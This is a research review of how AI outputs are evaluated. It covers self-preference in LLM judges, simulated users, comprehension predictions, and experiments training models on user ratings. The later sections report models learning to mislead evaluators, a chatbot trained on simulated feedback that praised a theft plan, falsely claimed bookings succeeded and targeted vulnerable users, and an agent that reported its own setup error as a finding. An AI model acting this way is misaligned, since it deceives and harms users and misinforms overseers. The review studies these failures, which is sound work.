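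Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a test that code must pass. They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and calculated

self-preference ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers / share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers

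A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient with everyone also scores 1, because leniency raises both shares.

On coding tests, eight of twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. These ranged from 1.17 for Llama 4 Scout to 20.15 for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78 and GPT-oss-120B at 5.97. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97%. It could have a high ratio without recognising its own code and excusing it. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write code for the wrong task and then approve that code because of the same misreading. It can easily spot another model's mistake if it would not have made that mistake itself.

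HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective requirements. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 on it, but several other judges had ratios below 1, which means they were stricter with their own answers. GPT-5 rated its own performance about four points higher than a panel of models did, and across judges the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. Judges showed more self-preference on requirements about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

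Pombal and colleagues found that, on simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it scored them one at a time or checked them against a list. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, so differences in quality could not create the bias. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, and judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images and found self-preference in all of them, though it was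 relatively low in GPT-4o.

Recent models still fall short of professional standards on some tasks, and they can report the results of their own mistakes as findings. In November 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that a human reviewer noticed.

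Older models showed related preferences too. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models chose between products or academic papers, they tended to pick those described by language models over those described by people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 was better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

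A model may favour its own answers without recognising them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may prefer a certain style and therefore both write in it and rate it highly. Hiding names had only a small effect, which fits this explanation, although a model might also recognise its own writing without a name.

How much self-preference matters depends on what the judge compares. In best-of-n selection, a bias that favours all of a model's drafts equally has no effect on the choice. The bias can do more damage when a developer uses a new model to judge its own answers against those of the old version or a competitor. Blind spots are a problem in both situations, and generating more drafts won't help if they all contain the same unnoticed error.

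### Simulated users compared with real ones

A model can play the user, continue the conversation and then give a rating, instead of judging a response from outside. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such ratings match those of real users. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers either solved a mathematics problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document, such as an email or a blog post, with an AI assistant. The workers talked to nine models and rated each interaction from 1 to 10.

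GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations on the same tasks. In a separate step, it rated the assistants in those conversations on the same criteria the workers had used. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings using Spearman's ρ, a correlation based on rankings.

| Task | Plain simulated user | Simulated user with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |

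The profiles describe a user's habits, such as how long their messages are, how they give feedback and whether they ask for clarification. For document writing, they also include the user's preferences for the text. Simulated students wrote about 90 words per message without a profile and 24 with one, compared with 16 for real students. With profiles, the simulated users were also less polite and no longer explained every step of their reasoning.

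These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, each made up of one assistant's conversations at one level of difficulty or for one type of document. This is finer than comparing whole models but coarser than comparing single responses, so the correlations can't show how well a simulated user predicts one person's reaction. With only 27 groups, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 is also wide, roughly 0.55 to 0.89. In document writing, the workers gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones, so much of the agreement there may come from recognising those two.

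The profiles also gave the simulated users an advantage that they wouldn't have in practice. GPT-4o wrote each profile after reading the same conversation whose rating the researchers wanted to match. If the real user had sent short, irritated corrections, the profile could have included this as a feedback style. A developer testing a new assistant has to use profiles from past conversations with other assistants.

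Real users don't agree closely with one another either. When two workers used the same assistant for the same document topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of cases. For tutoring on the same problem, the figure was 56%, based on only 34 pairs. In about a third of those pairs, one worker reached the correct answer and the other didn't. A single simulated conversation, even a realistic one, is therefore a poor guide to what the next real user will experience.

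Part of the remaining mismatch comes from the rating step. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its group averages correlated with the workers' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. The correlations fell further, to 0.77 and 0.70, with simulated conversations. GPT-4o was also one of the assistants under test, but neither it nor the four other models tested as raters showed any sign of favouring itself. They rated one conversation at a time, a format in which Pombal and colleagues also found weaker self-preference.

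The researchers then used their best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones. Higher ratings did not always mean better results. On 50 mathematics problems, simulated students rated GPT-4.1 slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (8.87 compared with 8.70), but reached the right answer 76% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Claude. With so few problems, chance may explain some of that difference.

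The published comparison doesn't show whether simulated users are easier or harder to please than real ones. Dou and colleagues standardised the workers' ratings, and a correlation stays the same even if every simulated rating is two points too high. The plain simulated users' long, polite messages suggest that they may be too easy to please. A student who explains all her reasoning tells a tutor much more than one who types a few words, so the assistant may perform better with simulated students than with real ones. However, in Chen and colleagues' study, models that read complete coding sessions predicted lower ratings than users gave. Those models were rating sessions they hadn't taken part in, so the direction of the error may depend on the model's role.

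A constant error of this kind wouldn't change how assistants rank, but it matters when a system acts on a fixed threshold, like the draft-and-revise system of Zeng and colleagues, which revises a draft when it predicts an unsatisfied reply. The system will send responses that it should have revised if the simulated user is too easy to please, and will rewrite responses that real users would have liked if the simulated user is too hard to please. Developers could measure the error by having real users rate the same assistants on the same tasks and comparing their average ratings with the simulated user's before standardising either set.

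## Reading tests: predicted, felt and measured comprehension

Researchers can check a predicted satisfaction score only against users' reactions. They have better evidence for comprehension, because someone who has understood a text can answer questions about it. In a reading test, researchers can compare a model's prediction with how well readers think they understood the text and with how well they do on a quiz.

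### Google's simplification loop

The best case for using predicted readability comes from Guidroz and colleagues at Google, who built a tool in 2025 that rewrites difficult text without dropping information. Their method improves the rewriting model's prompt, without changing the model, by repeating four steps.

1. **Rewriting.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model, follows the current prompt to simplify texts from a set of 123, which average about 60 words.
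2. **Readability.** Gemini Ultra grades each rewritten text from 1 to 10. The researchers had refined the grader's own prompt using people's judgements of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts.
3. **Lost meaning.** Gemini 1.5 Pro splits the original into single claims, looks for each one in the rewritten text, and lists any claims that are new. It gives 1 error point for a lost detail, 2 for a missing claim and 4 for a false one.
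4. **Revision.** Gemini revises the prompt, and the next round begins.

The score for a prompt is its average readability grade minus a tenth of its average error points. Without the error points, the loop could raise the score by leaving out whatever is hard to explain. But a false claim lowers the score by only 0.4, so a rewritten text that gains a full point of readability and contains two false claims still scores higher.

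The loop ran for 824 rounds, until the scores stopped improving. The researchers then picked one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples.

### The randomised trial

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 4,563 people and randomly assigned them to read original texts, simplified texts or both. Each person read about one of six subjects and had no background in it. After each text, they answered two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The researchers had written the questions without seeing the simplified versions.

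Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same when readers could no longer see the text while answering. On five-point scales, perceived ease rose by 0.33 and readers' confidence in their answers by 0.24.

| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) | Clear rise in confidence |
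|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 14.6 | Yes |
| Finance | 5.5 | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 | No |
| Law | 3.5 | Yes |
| Biology | No gain reported | Yes |
| Literature and philosophy | No gain reported | Yes |

Only the biomedical gain is clearly real, with an interval from 8.7 to 20.6 points. The paper also describes the gains in finance, law and technology as significant, but gains of 3.5 and 3.8 points could be due to chance if their intervals are about as wide. The six subjects are roughly equal in size and average a gain of 3.9 points, so biology and literature must have averaged a loss of about 2 points, which could also be due to chance.

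Scores on the biomedical texts had the most room to improve, because readers of the originals got many of the questions wrong. The largest gain on any question, 38 points, was on one about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original mentions impaired gas exchange at the end of a long sentence, while the simplified text has a separate sentence stating that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

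In biology and literature, readers became more confident without any reported improvement in their answers. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that a rise in confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. They also note that their participants were paid survey-takers who had not chosen to read about these subjects, so people who want the information may benefit more or less than the participants did.

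The trial is good evidence for the finished tool but weaker evidence for the readability score. Guidroz and colleagues don't report whether the texts with the largest predicted improvements also produced the largest quiz gains. A lower-scoring prompt from an earlier round might have worked just as well.

### Explanations that only feel useful

People often misjudge how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their participants felt they knew how zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which even scientifically accurate videos led learners to overestimate what they had understood.

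In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people notice when an explanation teaches them nothing. They asked 189 Americans to choose when fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each one. A third received no explanation, and another third received an empty one, such as a statement that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest received a reason they could apply to other cases, such as that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. The researchers wrote all the explanations.

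Participants then did ten more cases without explanations. Their choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after empty ones. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not (*p* = 0.07). The bonus participants earned for accuracy, a second measure, was higher after useful explanations than after empty ones or none.

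People who received empty explanations were as satisfied with the AI agent as those who received useful ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer relying only on these ratings would therefore have had no reason to choose the useful explanations.

Other survey questions were more informative. Participants who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (*r* = −0.39), as did those who felt that the explanations had helped (*r* = −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (*r* = −0.07). It may be better to ask users whether a response prepared them to do something than whether they liked it. But these participants had seen their errors and bonuses during the test, before the survey, so they could have judged the explanations by their results. Chatbot users rarely get such clear feedback before they rate a response.

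Explanations can also make people overconfident that an answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that longer explanations raised users' confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models are now old, but people's reaction to length may have changed less than the models have.

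The effect depends on what the user already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who thought they might solve a problem given more time seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation. People who could not solve the problem at all did better with any of several kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, so removing explanations would hurt some of the people who most need help.

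### Summaries of medical research

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of predicted, felt and measured comprehension. The study used 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions. The readers were 150 online workers without medical training, who rated the summaries they read and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

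The GPT-4 summaries scored as easier than the human-written ones on three standard readability formulas. Readers rated the two kinds about equally but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. When readers wrote down what they remembered, there was no significant difference.

The quiz may have favoured the human-written summaries. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and if it worked from those summaries, the questions would have matched their content more closely. The result is also compatible with Google's trial, where the simplified texts only had to be clearer than the difficult originals, which is easier than being clearer than a plain summary by a skilled writer.

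Readers' ratings were still weakly related to their comprehension. Among responses that passed stricter quality checks, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4 to 5 percentage points more correct answers. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the correlation was only about 0.10 to 0.14.

A newer model did better against human writers. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews and took a quiz on each. They then asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot questions about three other reviews, and the model wrote them personalised summaries based on those conversations. The average quiz score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones. Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they judged, by an average of 0.29 points out of 5. Because the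 personalised summaries always came last, practice could explain part of the gain in quiz scores.

Average ratings and quiz scores rose together, but people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the quiz. No correlation between individuals' ratings and scores was stronger than 0.08. With only 50 people, the study can't rule out a true correlation of 0.3, so its results are consistent with the weak relation Guo and colleagues found. In both studies, a reader's rating was a poor predictor of how much that reader understood.

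Better comprehension doesn't guarantee that the information is right. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader and asked it to adapt the summary. The share of added explanations that an automatic check could confirm from medical papers fell from 64% to 51%. Unconfirmed explanations may still be correct.

### What a study misses without a quiz

Many studies measure only perceived understanding. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred a language model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. The model had sometimes replaced technical terms such as "latent variables" with vaguer phrases, which made the text easier to read but less precise, and readers who don't know the original terms can't tell what was lost.

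*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, August 2026) has the same limitation, although its experiment had more participants. 128 people saw seven charts about how AI models had made their predictions. One was a picture of a circuit board with a bright patch where a model had detected a possible defect. Everyone saw each chart both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the model works".

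With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose perceived understanding rose more also gained more trust, and this relation accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point average gain in trust. Participants answered no questions about what the charts showed, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have produced either real understanding or an illusion of it.

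At least some of it may have been an illusion. The explanation of the circuit board is well over 100 words long, yet across all the charts people spent only about 5% more time on a page when it included an explanation, a difference within the margin of error. They may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also prompted to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original studies, so it wrote in the circuit-board explanation that pictures like this one had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works. Of the seven charts, the circuit-board one had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

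A short quiz could have shown whether participants understood the model. For example, they could have looked at a new picture and identified the part of the board that the model classified as faulty. Adding a group that received empty explanations, as Shymanski and colleagues did, would also have shown how much of the gain came from having any text at all.

### Readability formulas

The oldest predictors of comprehension are formulas. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

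grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Keep paying rent until the heat works" has seven words and nine syllables, so its grade is 2.3. Replacing "keep" with "stop" reverses the advice but doesn't change the grade, and neither does shuffling the words. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, which usually increases with difficulty. That relation can break down once a writer, or a model in training, shortens words and sentences to lower the grade.

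*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability measures with people's judgements of how readable plain-language summaries were. Most of the measures, including Flesch–Kincaid, correlated poorly with the judgements. Language models did better, with the best reaching *r* = 0.56, and were also better at recognising when a text required background knowledge. But this comparison relied on people's opinions of the texts, and readers in Guo and colleagues' study thought equally well of summaries that differed in how much they helped with the quiz.

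Eye-tracking can also test the formulas, because it can show how easily people read without asking them. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that widely used readability scores predicted reading ease poorly. Word length and word frequency did better, as did *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected each word is in its context. The paper also notes that a text can become easier to read without readers understanding it better.

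Guo and colleagues tested ten more automatic measures against quiz results, and only QAEval was a statistically significant predictor. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. A QAEval score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4 percentage points more correct answers from human readers, close to the figure for readers' own ratings. Measures that count words shared with a reference summary barely predicted quiz results.

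QAEval has a model answer questions about a summary in place of a human reader. This can show whether the summary contains the necessary facts, but it is less suited to showing whether a person would understand them, because a capable model can understand sentences that most readers could not follow.

### Models that find everything easy

Schools and examination boards usually find out how hard a new question is by trying it on hundreds of students first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested whether language models could replace these trials. They gave 21 models about 4,200 questions from four tests, together with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. They then used rank correlation to compare the estimates with difficulty levels based on real students' results.

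| Test | Average correlation | Best model's correlation | Hardest questions that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 0.36 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 32.2% |

The last column covers the hardest questions, meaning the third of each test that students found most difficult. Nearly all the models could answer most of these questions on the medical exam.

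More capable models weren't always better at estimating difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 over the four tests, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Models' estimates agreed more with one another than with students' results, so averaging the estimates of several models wouldn't remove the errors they share. The estimates also clustered at the easy end of the scale. A comprehension score with the same bias would predict that most users will understand most responses, and would rarely identify the cases where they don't.

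A standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows why a strong model's own performance is of little help. The probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A student with ability 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 1. For a model with ability 6, the chances are 99.9% and 99.3%, so someone who tests only the model would need hundreds of attempts at each question to notice that one is harder. Li, Chen and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty from the models' mistakes, and the results correlated with how difficult the questions were for students at only 0.13 to 0.39.

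A model asked to play a weaker student can imitate the student's writing more easily than the student's mistakes. Dou and colleagues' profiles made simulated students write more like real ones. But when Li, Chen and colleagues told models to answer as a student with low ability, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%.

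Role-play was more useful for estimating difficulty than for imitating errors. Averaging a model's estimates across student roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the improvement to averaging, which cancels some noise, rather than to successful imitation. They only prompted the models, so training one on real students' wrong answers might work better.

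The models' difficulty ratings were also only weakly related to their own mistakes. Given a question it had answered wrongly and one it had answered correctly, a model rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 67%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate difficulty better. But because newer models make fewer mistakes on such tests, their errors will contain even less information about students.

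Some difficulty estimates are poor even when the model has data that should make the task much easier. Jain, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to estimate the difficulty of questions on vocabulary, grammar and basic reading. The prompt included summary data on how students had performed. GPT-4o's estimates followed the general trend but missed the extremes, and o1's clustered even more tightly around the middle.

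All of these estimates are for groups of students. Predicting whether one person will understand one response is probably harder, because the model must infer what that person knows from a few messages. The tenant in the invented example might know what an eviction notice is but have never heard of depositing rent with a court.

### A test of comprehension predictions for chat responses

A brief literature search found no study in which a model predicts how well a user will understand its chat response and the user then takes a quiz on it. Some studies come close. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), learners reread each chatbot reply, marked the words they had not understood and reported whether they had followed the overall meaning, which gives a detailed measure of perceived understanding. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in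 Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people discussed a topic with a language model and then took a comprehension test, which measured what they understood after the whole conversation rather than after a single response.

A direct test would need a topic that users want to learn about and a quiz written by experts. It could have five steps.

1. The user answers a few of the quiz questions, to show what they already know, and then asks the model about the topic.
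2. The model writes two drafts without seeing the quiz.
3. For each draft, a predictor reads the conversation and the remaining quiz questions, and estimates the probability that this user will answer each one correctly.
4. The system sends one of the drafts, chosen at random.
5. The user rates their own understanding, then answers the questions without looking at the response. They answer again a few days later.

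The experts should base the quiz on verified facts, not on the drafts. Otherwise the tenant would get full marks for learning Draft A's false claim that she can simply stop paying rent. If researchers also want to know whether she understood what she read, they can add questions about the draft and report the two results separately.

The results would show whether the predictions are calibrated and whether the predictor does better than simpler methods, such as using the user's score on the first few questions or asking the user how well they understood. About 200 users would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual quiz scores.

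A high correlation would not by itself justify choosing drafts by their predicted scores, because the predictor might only be identifying which users are good at quizzes. Step 4 chooses drafts at random, so this can be checked. If the predictions are useful for selection, users who receive the draft with the higher predicted score should do better on the quiz than users who receive the other draft. Detecting a difference of 4 percentage points, about the gain in Google's trial, would take roughly 2,400 answers in each group, and more if each user answers several questions.

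Researchers could try a smaller version with Chan and colleagues' public data, which includes 150 cases in which someone questioned a chatbot, read a personalised summary and took a quiz. A model could try to predict the quiz score from the conversation and the summary. Many of the scores were perfect, though, which leaves little variation to predict. Each person also read only one summary of each review, so the data can't show whether that person would have understood a different draft better.

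## Training experiments with simulated user feedback

Researchers can test whether training a model to earn more approval makes it more useful or only more pleasing by comparing its behaviour after training with known answers or outcomes. Most of these experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, so their exact rates of bad behaviour don't describe current models, but training newer models on ratings creates the same incentive.

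### Whether people prefer agreement

A model can learn flattery from people's preferences only if people prefer it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response. Counting how often people chose the more agreeable one would be misleading, because it might also be friendlier or better informed. GPT-4 therefore compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

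chance that people chose A = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight, estimated from the data, that measures how much a feature matters when the other features are equal. For example, with α = 0.24, the response with more of the feature wins 56% of the time instead of 50%.

No feature had a much larger effect than that. Agreement with the user had one of the strongest effects, but people also favoured truthful responses. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Qualities missing from the list may also have affected people's choices, and the formula relies on GPT-4's labels.

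Sharma and colleagues also used the preference model behind Claude 2, from 2023, to choose the best of up to 32 responses. This made the responses less likely to adopt users' guesses or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic beforehand, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only cause. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy even in models with no training on feedback, but a later check on OpenAI's models did not.

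In another test, the Claude 2 preference model scored replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the appeal of agreement, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement.

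### Convincing answers that are wrong

People may also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the error in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this worse. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

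During training, automatic rewards replaced human evaluators. Training on the reading task used either a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments or one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

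| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its errors had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Those programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

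The reading experiment has serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model received only about the first tenth of a typical story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. In the flattery model, this corresponds to drafts that don't differ in quality, so any preference for flattery in the score, however slight, determines which draft wins.

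Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on other details. The first author of the original study told them that the reward model wasn't given the full story because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help.

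They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues' results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing. But the reading results don't show that ordinary training has this effect when a model can also raise its score by being right. The programming results are better evidence that it does, because most of the problem descriptions were complete.

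### Training on a simulated user's ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or another harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
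| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | The user asks a leading question | To agree, however extreme the view |

The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Each round of further training had four steps.

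1. **Conversation.** The chatbot writes one or two responses to each simulated user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. **Rating.** A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each response from 1 to 10. Another copy of Llama 3 8B does this in most settings, and GPT-4o-mini does it in the advice setting. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each.
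3. **Selection.** The top sixteenth of conversations count as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. In a round with 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. **Training.** A method called KTO, which doesn't need paired responses, makes the chatbot's responses in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. At the start, the chatbot gave almost no harmful responses, except for some of its advice on risky actions. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist wanted to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion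 parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

The settings favoured this result because the booking tool always failed and simulated users who took a risk had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often a real chatbot would lie about a booking, but it does show that ratings can be enough to overcome a model's safety training, even if nobody tells the model to deceive users.

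The reward was also simpler than in commercial training. OpenAI, for example, combines user reactions with rewards for correctness and safety, and a reward for correctness would count against a false claim that a booking had succeeded. Whether it would outweigh the reward for pleasing the user depends on how the two are weighted, which Williams and colleagues did not test.

### Singling out vulnerable users

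Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so in a second version of the therapy setting, only some of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for doing so. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described these vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

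The chatbot could also learn from less obvious cues. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than with the original notes. In another test, both groups sent the same opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, so it is unclear whether the chatbot would learn from such faint cues if only 2% of users were vulnerable.

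Training on extreme ratings can give a small group of users a lot of influence. Suppose a developer ranks all users' conversations together and trains on the top sixteenth, or 6.25%. If 2% of users give the highest ratings because the chatbot encourages their worst ideas, their conversations will make up almost a third of the positive examples (2/6.25 = 32%). A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations with the finished model will see about one from this group.

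### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

A simulated user may have weaknesses that people don't share. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that prompted models are predictable and cooperative as users, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that telling simulated users to be less polite changed which tasks looked difficult. An agent can learn to exploit this predictability during training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared training an agent with a simulated user whose replies varied very little and with one whose replies varied a lot. The agent earned higher rewards in training with the predictable user but did worse on a separate test.

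Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters if even a small minority of real people reward harmful responses. They argue that repeating the experiment on real users would be costly and possibly unethical, and they cite Wen and colleagues' tests with people as supporting evidence. That evidence is now weaker because critics, including Micah Carroll, Williams's co-first author, found faults in the reading experiment.

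Two experiments from 2025 give a more direct answer, because real people judged the output of models trained only on simulated feedback. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who compared messages in pairs, and the models learned from the ones they preferred. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 55.9% of comparisons. Real people preferred them at nearly the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

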